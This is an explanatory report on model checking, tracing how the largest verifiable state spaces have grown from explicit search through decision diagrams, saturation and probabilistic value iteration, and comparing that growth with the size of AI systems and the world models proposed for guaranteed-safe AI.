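# Growth of verifiable model size compared with growth of AI systems

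## What does it mean to verify a model, and how is its size counted?

Model checking is a way of proving by computer that a design behaves as its designers intended. An engineer writes a mathematical model of a system, such as a circuit, a communication protocol or a program, and specifies in a formal language what the system must always or never do. A program called a model checker then checks every situation the model can reach. If a requirement fails, the program usually prints a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently published the founding papers in 1981, and many hardware and software companies have since adopted the method. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis identify the number of situations as the method's main difficulty in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009).

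That difficulty now matters to AI safety because some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a proof that it meets a safety specification, or a bound on the probability that it does. Either would be relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, which should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees but acknowledges that they remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a verifiable world model as they act. These world models could be very large. Whether anyone could check them depends on how fast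 checkable models have grown, and on how fast AI systems and the environments they act in are growing.

### States, transitions and properties

The controller of a small lift, for example, might have three variables: the floor (1, 2 or 3), the door (open or shut) and the motor (running or off). A state assigns a value to every variable, such as floor 2, door shut, motor running, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states. A transition is a possible step from one state to the next, such as the motor starting while the door is shut. The states and transitions together form a transition system. The state space is the set of states that the system can reach from its start. If the controller is correct, the lift's state space has nine states, because the motor never runs with the door open, which rules out three of the 12.

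A simple model checker establishes this by search. It begins at the starting state, follows every transition, records each new state and stops when it finds no more. If none of the recorded states has the door open and the motor running, the lift meets its requirement. Engineers write such requirements as formulas in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for "always" and "eventually". Clarke and colleagues report that, for one widely used temporal logic, the running time grows in proportion to the size of the state graph multiplied by the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so the size of the model accounts for nearly all of the running time.

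The proof concerns the model, and it carries over to the real lift only if the model is faithful. In his part of the lecture, Sifakis said he thought faithful models were fairly easy to get for chips, because the design files translate into exact logical equations, but harder to get for software. For systems that combine the two, nobody in 2009 knew how to build a faithful model at the same level of detail. A world model can't be built the way a chip model is, because there is no design file to translate.

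### Probabilities and the lost message

The lift either obeys its rule or breaks it, but for a radio link or a worn part, the requirement is about how likely a failure is. The usual model here is the Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of moving to its successors, and these add up to 1. As Parker (2011) explains in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, the system's future depends only on its current state, not on how it got there.

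Consider a sender with one message. Each attempt delivers the message with probability 0.9, leaves the sender to try again with probability 0.08, and loses the message for good with probability 0.02. The chain has three states: sending, delivered and lost. Let p be the probability that the message eventually ends up lost. The sender may lose it at the first attempt, with probability 0.02. Or the sender may land back in the sending state, with probability 0.08, and from there the probability of loss is p once more. So

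p = 0.02 + 0.08p

0.92p = 0.02

p = 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.0217

Adding up the probabilities of the separate routes to a loss, 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.02 + 0.08² × 0.02 and so on, gives the same figure, 0.0217. The model therefore meets the requirement "loss has probability at most 0.03". It would fail a limit of 0.02, because a single attempt already loses the message with that probability and every retry is another chance to lose it.

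Parker sets up the same kind of equation for a chain of any size. Each state has one unknown, which is 1 if the state is already a target (here, "lost"), 0 if no path leads from it to a target, and otherwise the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. A program can solve the equations directly, or it can start from zero and substitute repeatedly, which for the message gives 0.02, 0.0216, 0.021728 and so on towards the limit. Requirements in practice are much like the one above. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives the example of a server whose probability of taking more than one second to respond must be at most 0.02.

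Many systems also involve decisions that can't be assigned probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) models these by having a controller or an adversary pick an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. For example, the sender might choose at each attempt between the channel above and a second channel, which delivers the message with probability 0.95, forces a retry with probability 0.01 and loses the message with probability 0.04. A sender who always uses the second channel loses the message with probability 0.04/0.99, or about 0.040.

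A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing a policy removes the choices from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, which *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines as an MDP with one choice per state. A requirement on an MDP therefore has to specify which policies it covers. The requirement that loss has probability at most 0.03 holds under some policy but not under every policy, because the sender could always take the worse channel. Security analysts care about whether a requirement holds under every policy, since the choices in their models represent an attacker's moves. Robot designers often start by asking whether it holds under some policy, and have the model checker find that policy.

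### State explosion

All of these models are tiny, but adding variables or parts quickly increases the number of states. An n-bit counter has 2^n states, so 8 bits give 256 states and 32 bits give more than four billion. If n machines have m states each, the whole system can have up to m^n states, because every state of one machine can in principle occur together with every state of the others. Ten machines with four states each can have 4^10 = 1,048,576 states, and an eleventh raises the total to about four million. Forty copies of the three-state message sender, running side by side, have 3^40 states, more than 10^19.

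The state space grows exponentially as machines are added, a problem called state explosion. The figure m^n is an upper limit, and machines that wait for one another will reach fewer combinations. But Clarke and colleagues point out that no method avoids the problem in the worst case, provided that a standard conjecture of complexity theory is true. Progress has come on special types of system that are common in practice.

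The children's board game Orchard, which Volk and colleagues use as their running example, illustrates the effect. Players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With two trees, two pieces of fruit on each and the raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. While the game is on, there are eight ways for the trees to hold some fruit, two positions for the raven and five conditions of the die (not yet thrown, or showing one of four outcomes), which makes 80 states. The players have won in two more states, and the raven has won in the other eight. The full game has the same rules but four trees with four pieces of fruit on each, and its model has around 22,500 states.

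### Units of size

The simplest measure of a model's size is its number of states. The FAQ for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, also includes the number of transitions, since time and memory are often proportional to both.

State counts soon become unwieldy, so it helps to convert them into bits of state, the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. Each additional bit doubles the number of states. Rounded up, the number of bits is the number of yes-or-no variables a tool needs to give every state its own label. A count of 10^n states is about 3.32n bits. Clarke and colleagues write that plain enumeration may be adequate for systems with about 10^6 states. They report that decision diagrams, a compact way of storing whole sets of states, raised the count past 10^20, and that later refinements raised it past 10^120.

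| Model | States | Bits of state | Memory at 8 bytes per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message sender | 3 | 1.6 | 24 bytes |
| Plain enumeration | 10^6 | about 20 | 8 MB |
| First results with decision diagrams | 10^20 | about 66 | 800 million TB |
| Later refinements | 10^120 | about 399 | 8 × 10^120 bytes |

The choice of unit changes how progress looks. Between the last two rows, the number of states rises by a factor of 10^100, while the number of bits rises by a factor of six. Growth that looks steep in states can look fairly gentle in bits, and comparing one trend in states with another in a logarithmic unit can give almost any answer.

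Memory is the limit that users run into in practice. PRISM's default method keeps two to four arrays, each with an 8-byte number for every state. According to the manual, one array for 10^7 states takes about 75 MB, and a typical PC can handle models of 10^7 to 10^8 states. At that rate no computer could hold 10^20 states, as the last column of the table shows. The proofs at that size were possible because circuits and protocols contain many regularities, and a decision diagram stores each regularity once instead of repeating it for every state. The manual also describes a PRISM method based purely on diagrams, which can handle extremely large models when they have a lot of structure but often performs poorly when they contain many distinct probabilities. Two models with equal bits of state can therefore need very different amounts of memory.

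AI developers instead measure their systems by parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and by training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used in training. Neither measures the number of possible states. A parameter count is more like the length of a game's rule book, while a state count is like the number of positions that can arise in play. A short rule book can allow a vast number of positions, just as the short descriptions of the ten machines and the forty senders allowed a vast number of states.

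In language models, the number of states is only loosely connected to the number of parameters. A language model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to some maximum length, its context window, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats every possible string up to that length as a state. Adding a token is a transition, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are roughly T^K states. The paper applies this construction to a small network with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. A network with a billion parameters and the same vocabulary and window would also have 14 states.

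Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has about 10^9632 non-zero transitions. The number of states is smaller by a factor of about 50,000, the size of the vocabulary, but identifying a single state would still take about 32,000 bits. Doubling the context window would square the number of states while adding few or no parameters.

Most of those strings are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones at around T × b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that can sensibly come next and is far smaller than T. Even if b were only 10, GPT-3's 2,048-token window would leave about 6,800 bits. A verifier probably couldn't ignore the meaningless strings anyway, since users are free to type gibberish and some do so on purpose.

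Environment states, the configurations that an AI system's surroundings can take, are the closest to what a model checker counts, but also the hardest to define precisely. A warehouse with 100 shelves, each full or empty, has 2^100 states, or 100 bits. If a robot is added, the count also depends on the precision used to record its position. Recording its position on the floor to the millimetre instead of the centimetre multiplies the number of states by 100, which adds nearly seven bits. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann calls for modelling languages that don't assume finite or discrete state spaces. A model with a continuous state space has no finite number of states until someone divides the space into a grid.

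## How did the largest checkable state space grow before probabilities were added?

The first demonstrations of model checking used small models without probabilities. In 1983, Clarke, Emerson and Prasad Sistla tried their algorithm on a 20-state version of the alternating bit protocol, a scheme for resending lost messages. In *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994), Clarke, Grumberg and Long verified a circuit with more than 10^1300 states, also without probabilities.

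Most of the early figures in the table below come from Clarke, Grumberg and Long's summary of the field's first decade. Burch, Clarke and colleagues checked the pipeline circuit in *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992). In *Saturation* (2001), Ciardo, Lüttgen and Siminiceanu computed the state space of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about sharing forks.

| Year | System | Method | States | Bits of state |
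|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Alternating bit protocol | Explicit search | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1986 | Small protocols and circuits | Explicit search | several thousand | about 12 |
| 1990 | First examples with decision diagrams | Decision diagrams | over 10^20 | 66 |
| 1991 | Later examples | Refined decision diagrams | over 10^100 | 332 |
| 1992 | Pipeline circuit with 12-bit registers | Decision diagrams | 1.5 × 10^29 | 97 |
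| 1994 | Arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits | Decision diagrams and abstraction | over 10^1300 | over 4,300 |
| 2001 | 1,000 dining philosophers | Saturation | 9.2 × 10^626 | 2,083 |

The Turing lecture reports that the 1991 refinements eventually made it possible to check a system with over 10^120 states, but it doesn't name the system. The counts in the series measure different things and don't rise steadily. The 1994 figure exceeds the 2001 figure by more than 600 orders of magnitude.

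### Explicit search in the 1980s

Explicit search, the method used on the lift, needs a table with an entry for every state. Once researchers developed special programming languages for describing transition systems, they could check several thousand states instead of 20. By 1986 this was enough to find subtle errors in real, though fairly small, protocols and circuits.

In 2001 Ciardo, Lüttgen and Siminiceanu still wrote that traditional explicit search could handle about 10^6 states, the same figure as in the Turing lecture. To get from those 20 bits of state to the 66 bits reached in 1990, the table of states would have to double in size 46 times. If computer memory had doubled every two years, hardware improvements alone would have taken about 90 years to achieve this.

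### How a decision diagram stores a set of states

In the autumn of 1987, Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realized that he could store sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs) instead of listing each state in a table, as Clarke and colleagues recall in their Turing lecture. Randal Bryant had described BDDs in 1986 as a compact way to represent Boolean functions.

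A state made of yes-or-no variables can be written as a string of ones and zeros, and a set of states can be defined by a rule that accepts some strings and rejects the rest. For example, four switches, a, b, c and d, have 16 possible states, and in seven of them a and b are both on, or c and d are both on. A decision tree could store this set of seven by testing a, then b, then c, then d, and ending in a leaf marked 1 if the state is in the set and 0 if it isn't. But the tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves, so it saves no space over listing the states.

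McMillan (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, his doctoral thesis, reduces such a tree with two rules. Where two subtrees are identical, keep one copy and point both branches to it. Where both branches of a test lead to the same place, delete the test, since its result makes no difference. Working from the leaves upwards, these rules shrink the example to four tests and two leaves:

| Test | If off, go to | If on, go to |
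|---|---|---|
| a | c | b |
| b | c | 1 |
| c | 0 | d |
| d | 0 | 1 |

To look up the state with a, c and d on and b off, a program starts at a, moves through b, c and d, and ends at 1, which means the state is in the set. The program can also count the states in the set without listing them. The route through a and b reaches 1 without testing c or d, so it covers four states. The route from a directly to c and d skips b, so it covers two. The route through all four tests covers one, for a total of seven.

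If we add 100 more switches that the rule ignores, the diagram doesn't change, because the second rule deletes every test of a new switch. But the set now contains 7 × 2^100 states, or about 9 × 10^30. This exceeds the record of 1990, although the diagram still has only four tests and the problem is no harder.

Bryant also proved that, for a fixed variable order, each set has exactly one fully reduced diagram. A program can therefore check in a single step whether two sets are equal, however large they are.

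### Computing the reachable states

The transitions need a diagram of their own. Each variable gets a second copy for its value after the step, and the diagram accepts a pair of states if the model can move from the first to the second. The program starts with the diagram of the starting states and repeats four operations:

1. Combine the set found so far with the transition diagram, which leaves the pairs whose first state is already in the set.
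2. Drop the first state of each pair and keep the successors.
3. Add the successors to the set.
4. Compare the new set with the old one, and stop if they are the same.

The set at which the program stops is called a fixed point, because another round would leave it unchanged. A two-bit counter that starts at 00 and counts upwards shows how the diagram changes along the way:

| Round | States found | Rule that describes them | Tests in the diagram |
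|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | both bits are 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 00, 01 | the first bit is 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 00, 01, 10 | the bits are not both 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | anything | 0 |
| 5 | no new states | anything | 0 |

The diagram needs two tests to describe one state but none to describe all four. In larger models too, the intermediate diagrams can be much bigger than the final one, so a program can run out of memory even when the final diagram would be small.

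The number of rounds can also be a problem. McMillan gives the worst case as 2^n + 1 rounds for n variables. The counter reaches this limit, taking five rounds for two bits, so a 32-bit counter would take more than four billion rounds to arrive at a diagram with no tests. McMillan adds that the number of rounds is often quite small in practice. Burch and colleagues describe a shortcut called iterative squaring, which computes what the system can reach in two steps, then four, then eight. It cuts the number of rounds to roughly the logarithm of the original, but they warn that the diagrams it needs are often impractically large.

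Once the program has the reachable set, it can check a requirement like the lift's by intersecting that set with the forbidden states. The requirement holds if the intersection is empty. McMillan checks other temporal formulas with similar fixed-point computations, which follow the transitions backwards from the states of interest.

Operations 1 and 2 are the costly part of each round. Written as a formula, they compute

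∃x (S(x) ∧ T(x, x′))

where S is the current set, T is the transition relation, x is the present state and x′ is the next one. NuSMV's *Partitioning of the model*, from the manual of a symbolic model checker, notes that this calculation works quite well in practice but takes exponential time in the worst case. McMillan merges the two operations so that the program never has to build the intermediate diagram, which would have twice as many variables as the final one. Engineers can also split the transition relation into many small diagrams. This usually costs running time, but it lets larger circuits fit in memory.

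### Variable order

The order of the tests can determine whether a diagram fits in memory. Suppose a set contains every state in which two n-bit numbers, x and y, are equal. If the tests alternate between the numbers (x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on), the diagram can compare one pair of bits at a time. Each pair needs three nodes: one to test the x bit and two to test the y bit, one for each value of the x bit. Any mismatch leads straight to the 0 leaf. With the two leaves, the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes.

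If all the x bits come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for every possible value of x before it can test any bit of y. The x tests form a full tree of 2^n − 1 nodes. There are then 2^n tests of y1. Once y1 has matched x1, the value of x1 no longer matters, so branches merge and only half as many tests of y2 remain. The number keeps halving until there are two tests of the last bit, and the y tests add up to 2^(n+1) − 2. With the leaves, the total is

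(2^n − 1) + (2^(n+1) − 2) + 2 = 3·2^n − 1

| Bits in each number | States in the set | Nodes, alternating order | Nodes, all x bits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 26 | 767 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 50 | 196,607 |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | 98 | about 12.9 billion |

The set is the same in both columns, but in the worse order the diagram is about three times as large as a plain list of the states. Transition relations contain many such equality tests, because a variable that doesn't change in a step must have the same value before and after it, so it makes sense to place each variable next to its second copy.

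Burch and colleagues grouped the variables in their pipeline circuits similarly, putting all those for one bit position together. Only a fixed number of signals, mainly control bits and the carry, passed from one group to the next, so the diagram grew roughly in proportion to the width of the registers. Each circuit reads two numbers from four registers, combines them and writes the result back three clock cycles later. The main requirement was that the right result should arrive in the right register, unless a stall signal had interrupted the instruction. The 8-bit version, which computed the exclusive-or of its inputs, needed 42,000 nodes for its transition relation and about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation.

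The 12-bit circuit has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. Doubling the width of the registers would roughly square that number but only double the size of the diagram, so anyone could set a new record by widening the registers.

Multiplication is an exception, because almost every bit of the result depends on many bits of both inputs. Clarke and colleagues cite a proof that the diagram for a multiplier's middle output bit grows exponentially with the length of the inputs, however the input bits are ordered. Burch and colleagues expected their diagrams to become unmanageable if their circuits could multiply, or even shift a number by a variable amount. The multiplier in the proof has no memory, so it has no state space to explode, yet at a modest width its diagram is too large for a method that handled 10^29 states. According to *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based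 System Requirements*, by Chan, Anderson and colleagues, the limit is now the size of the diagrams rather than the number of reachable states, and that size depends on the structure of the system.

Regular structure is common enough for the method to be useful on real designs. McMillan used it to check a commercial multiprocessor's cache consistency protocol, which keeps the processors' copies of shared data in agreement. He found errors that arose only after complicated sequences of events, which random simulation would have been very unlikely to produce.

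Clarke, Grumberg and Long simplified the models of data-heavy circuits by replacing the values of a variable with a smaller set of abstract values. For arithmetic, they suggest keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed integer, and for bitwise logic, keeping a single bit. Their examples include a 16-bit by 16-bit multiplier and the circuit with more than 10^1300 states. That circuit's 64 registers of 64 bits hold 4,096 bits, which alone allow about 10^1233 combinations. Their program derives the abstract model directly from the text of the design and never builds the original state space. So 10^1300 is the number of states the proof covers, whereas in the 1990 examples the computer represented the states in a diagram.

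### Saturation and the thousand philosophers

In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. The system is asynchronous, meaning that the philosophers act without a common clock. The round-by-round method works poorly for such systems because every round applies the whole transition relation to the whole diagram, even though an action such as picking up one fork affects only a small part of it.

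Ciardo, Lüttgen and Siminiceanu took advantage of the fact that a program can apply events in any order, provided that it applies each one often enough. They used multi-valued decision diagrams, in which a test can have more than two branches, and gave each part of the system its own level. Their program works as follows:

1. Build the diagram of the starting state, with one node per level.
2. At the bottom node, apply every event that affects only that level, again and again, until no new states appear. The node is then saturated.
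3. Move up a level and apply every event that affects this level and possibly lower ones, but no higher ones. If an event creates a new node further down, saturate that node before going on.
4. Stop when the top node is saturated. The diagram then contains every reachable state.

In the round-by-round method, the program has to replace every unsaturated node before it finishes. Once a node is saturated, the program never has to change it again, and it may survive into the final diagram. Peak memory was therefore often close to the memory needed for the final answer.

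For 1,000 philosophers, the program found 9.18 × 10^626 states in under a second on an 800 MHz Pentium III PC, using 390 KB of memory. It was 384 times as fast on this model as an older decision-diagram algorithm in the same tool. The model itself partly explains these results, because each extra philosopher multiplies the number of states by about 4.2 while adding another piece of diagram much like its neighbours. For 100 philosophers the program found 4.97 × 10^62 states, and the count for 1,000 is that number raised to the tenth power. The diagram for 1,000 had 500 levels, with two philosophers on each, so it took less than 800 bytes per level. Ten thousand philosophers would have about 10^6270 states and would presumably fit in a few megabytes.

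In the same experiments, the number of states was a poor guide to difficulty. A model of a flexible manufacturing system had 2.7 × 10^21 states, more than 10^605 times fewer than the philosophers model, but took more than 9 MB, the most memory of any test. The worst model for every algorithm was the chess puzzle of placing queens on a board so that none attacks another. Even with 11 queens it has only about 167,000 states, which explicit search can easily store. Whether a queen can go on a square depends on the queens in many other rows, so the model has little of the local structure that makes diagrams small. The 10^627 states of the philosophers model reflect how regular it is. That count also comes from generating the state space, which is only the first part of model checking, and the program did not yet check temporal formulas.

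### Methods that made state counts less important

Several other methods prove a requirement, or find a violation, without constructing the whole state space. Partial-order reduction avoids exploring the same events in every possible order. If ten components each perform one action that doesn't affect the others, the actions can happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders and pass through 2^10 = 1,024 different states. All the orders end in the same state, so when the requirement doesn't depend on the states in between, a checker can follow one order and visit 11 states. Clarke and colleagues report that the model checker SPIN uses this method to great advantage, and explain that software suffers particularly from state explosion because it is often asynchronous. Burch and colleagues point out that the reduction doesn't help with a circuit whose parts all change on the same clock tick.

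Bounded model checking turns the search into a logic problem. The checker writes out k steps of the system as one long formula:

start(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ bad(sₖ)

The checker then passes the formula to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. A solution is a path of k steps from a starting state to a forbidden one. If there is no solution, the checker tries a larger k. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 latches, which are one-bit memory cells, and 9,499 inputs. The formula had four million variables, and the solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest bug, which was 37 steps long. The latches allow up to 2^9510 combinations, or about 10^2863, but the method did not require counting how many of them the circuit could reach.

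A failed search proves nothing about paths longer than k steps. It becomes a proof only when k reaches the greatest distance between any two states, measured along the shortest path, and this distance is hard to compute. Later algorithms use SAT solvers to produce full proofs. IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, builds a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every transition and rules out the forbidden states. For the lift, "the motor is off whenever the door is open" would be such a condition. Once the solver has confirmed it, there is no need to list or count the reachable states.

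Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates the choice of an abstract model. For example, a traffic light might cycle through green, yellow and red, and be required to always return to red. A first abstraction might merge green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green can turn to yellow, "go" has a transition to itself, so the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. The checker reports this violation, tests it against the original model and finds that it cannot happen there. It then uses the false alarm to split "go" back into green and yellow, and the next check succeeds.

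The loop relies on a theorem by Clarke, Grumberg and Long. If a requirement about all possible behaviours holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the original. A violation in the abstract model may be a false alarm, so the checker has to test each one. Several software model checkers work this way, including one from Microsoft's SLAM project. The size of the final abstract model depends on both the requirement and the system, so two proofs about the same program can need very different numbers of states.

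### What the Model Checking Contest measures

Since 2011, researchers have compared tools every year at the Model Checking Contest. The contest aims to find out which techniques suit which kinds of problem (Model Checking Contest, *Results for the MCC 2026*, 2026). It uses Petri nets, which describe a system through places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. A state is one arrangement of the tokens. Most of the models come in several sizes, called instances.

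*Model Checking Contest results for 2025* (Kordon, Hulin-Hubard and colleagues, 2025) lists 142 models with 1,855 instances, and *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) lists 147 models with 1,953 instances. In 2026 each run had one or four processor cores, 16 GB of memory, and either 30 or 60 minutes. The organisers ask for up to 16 answers per query and report that the tools together computed 79.01% of all answers in 2026.

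The 2026 results contain two tallies that differ noticeably. The table used to judge reliability appears to leave out most answers that only one tool found, while the awards tally includes them. Dividing each tally by the number of answers requested gives these approximate shares:

| Category | Reliability table, all tools combined | Awards tally, best single tool |
|---|---|---|
| State space, including the number of states | 49% | 70% |
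| Global properties, such as freedom from deadlock | 82% | 94% |
| Upper bounds on tokens | 90% | 96% |
| Reachability formulas | 95% | 96% |
| Branching-time temporal formulas | 51% | 74% |
| Linear-time temporal formulas | 89% | 93% |

Counting the states has the lowest share in both columns. The categories use the same nets, so there must be many nets for which a tool can determine whether particular states are reachable but can't count all the reachable states. The low share for branching-time formulas, which can express requirements such as "the system can always be restarted", shows that the type of requirement also matters.

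In 2025 the two leading tools in the state-space category, ITS-Tools and tedd, each returned 3,253 correct answers, about 44% of those requested. The comparable figure for 2026, 49%, is weak evidence of progress because the organisers had added 98 instances and four tools competed instead of two, giving more chances for one tool to confirm another's answer. Kordon and colleagues describe the 2026 results as "evolution, not revolution".

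The answers that can be cross-checked are highly reliable. In 2026 ITS-Tools had three wrong answers out of 183,862. A newcomer called TY, which its developer built with the help of generative AI, had 147 out of 45,041.

Neither year's presentation lists the largest state space that a tool counted. The awards tally gives every correct answer the same weight, regardless of the number of states. The size of a net's description also varies widely. Among the new models of 2026, one supply-chain net has up to 130,004 places and 80,003 transitions, while LastZero has four places and three transitions in its compact form. The organisers included LastZero in ten sizes.

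## Why are probabilistic models harder to check at the same size?

The program that found the 10^627 states of the dining philosophers needed only 390 KB of memory, because it just had to record which states belong to a set. To check a requirement such as "loss has probability at most 0.03", a program usually computes a separate probability for every state. Two states in the same set may lead to a loss with different probabilities, such as 0.02 and 0.021, and the program has to store both.

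Some questions about probabilistic models can be answered using only sets of states. Whether a loss is impossible or certain depends on which transitions exist, not on how likely they are, so a decision-diagram search can find the states where its probability is exactly 0 or 1. *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2002) reports that researchers had checked requirements with probability 0 or 1 on models with over 10^30 states, or about 100 bits. For probabilities in between, the largest models it cites had just over 10^10 states, or 33 bits.

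*Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020) explains that state explosion affects probabilistic checking twice. The program has to store the whole state space, including the probability of every transition. It then has to store lists of values with one entry per state, and update every entry many times.

### Value iteration

The probability p that the message sender from the first section loses its message satisfies p = 0.02 + 0.08p. A larger model has one such equation per state, and exact methods that solve them all at once don't scale well to large systems. Most tools instead use value iteration, which *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes as the most common choice because of its speed and scalability. The program gives the target state ("lost") the value 1 and every other state the value 0. In each round, it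 replaces the value of every undecided state with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. For the sending state, this produces the first section's values of 0.02, 0.0216, 0.021728 and so on. The value after k rounds is the probability of losing the message within k attempts, and it rises towards the true answer, 0.0217391, as k increases.

In an MDP, the program computes this average for every available action and keeps the largest:

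xₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ(s′)

Here xₖ(s) is the value of state s after k rounds, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum runs over all successors s′. If the target is a failure, the maximum gives the worst case over all policies, and a minimum in its place gives the best case. For the sender with two channels, the update is

xₖ₊₁ = max(0.02 + 0.08xₖ, 0.04 + 0.01xₖ)

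and the values are 0.04, 0.0404, 0.040404 and so on. The second channel gives the larger number in every round, so the worst policy is to use it every time. With a minimum, the first channel wins every round and the values are the same as before.

### Stopping too early

The values usually get closer to the answer without ever reaching it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. The traditional rule is to stop once no value changes by more than a small tolerance, such as 10^-6. This works for the message sender because each change is 0.08 times the one before, so the remaining changes add up to less than a tenth of the latest one.

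Stopping a calculation once its result changes by less than a set tolerance fails when the result converges slowly. For example, each attempt to send a message over a congested channel might lose it with probability 0.000001, deliver it with probability 0.000001 and otherwise force a retry. Loss and delivery are equally likely, so the correct probability of loss is 0.5. But the first round gives 0.000001, and a program with a tolerance of 10^-5 would stop there, even though the remaining changes add up to about 500,000 times the last one. Measuring each change relative to the current value helps, but not enough. With a relative tolerance of 10^-6, the program would stop after about 549,000 rounds and report 0.333.

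Widely used tools have made errors of this kind. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tested an MDP with 41 states and a correct answer of 0.5. A model checker called MRMC returned 0, and PRISM returned about 0.1943. The paper also reports inaccurate results on standard benchmarks. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) tested another small MDP, with a correct answer of 0.75. PRISM and Storm, a newer probabilistic model checker, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance of 10^-6.

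Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early underestimates the probability, which can make an unsafe system appear safe. If the target in the 41-state model were a failure and the requirement allowed a failure probability of at most 0.2, PRISM would have passed a system that fails half the time.

### A lower and an upper value for each state

Haddad and Monmege (2014) proposed a remedy called interval iteration, which they describe in more detail in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (2016). The program runs value iteration twice, once with the undecided states starting at 0 and once with them starting at 1. The true probability always lies between the two results. For the message sender with one channel, the values are:

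| Round | Lower value | Upper value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.028 | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 0.021728 | 0.02224 | 0.000512 |
| 4 | 0.021738 | 0.021779 | 0.000041 |

After two rounds, the program has proved that the probability of loss is between 0.02 and 0.03. If the user wants a number with an error below ε, the program continues until the gap between the bounds is less than 2ε and reports the midpoint.

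In an MDP the upper values can get stuck. Suppose the sender can also choose to wait, which leaves it in the sending state. The update for its upper value u becomes

u ← max(0.02 + 0.08u, 0.04 + 0.01u, u)

If u starts at 1, it stays at 1, although the true maximum is about 0.0404. The same thing happens when a policy can circle among several states forever, because the values of those states then keep one another too high. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) calls such a result a spurious fixpoint. Haddad and Monmege avoid it by first finding every group of states in which a policy can stay forever. For maximum probabilities, the program merges each group into a single state and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. In the example, this removes the waiting action, and the upper values become 0.10, 0.041, 0.04041 and so on.

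The guarantee requires more memory, because each state now needs two values, and it can take many rounds. On the model with the answer 0.75, PRISM and Storm both needed about 300,000 rounds of interval iteration. Even tiny models can be slow, because the two values can't meet until nearly all runs have ended. For example, a model that ends only after 20 heads in a row, and goes back to the start after every tail, has just 21 states but takes about two million tosses on average.

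Quatmann and Katoen found a faster way to compute bounds for many models. For each state, their program tracks the probability of reaching the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided. Dividing the first by the probability of having finished gives an estimate of how the undecided runs will end. On the congested channel, one attempt loses the message with probability 0.000001 and finishes with probability 0.000002, so after one round the ratio is 0.5, which is the exact answer. In larger models the ratio differs from state to state, and the smallest and largest ratios give the bounds. The method was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average, but it also stores two numbers per state.

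### Memory for values and transitions

The transitions take up memory on top of the 8 bytes for each value. A sparse matrix lists only the transitions that can occur. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker give its size as 4 bytes per state plus 12 bytes per transition in the journal version of *Probabilistic Symbolic Model Checking with PRISM*. At ten transitions per state, the matrix takes 124 bytes per state.

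| States | Bits of state | One value per state | Sparse matrix, ten transitions per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 27 | 0.8 GB | 12.4 GB |
| 10^10 | 33 | 80 GB | 1.24 TB |
| 10^11 | 37 | 800 GB | 12.4 TB |
| 10^20 | 66 | 8 × 10^20 bytes | 1.24 × 10^22 bytes |

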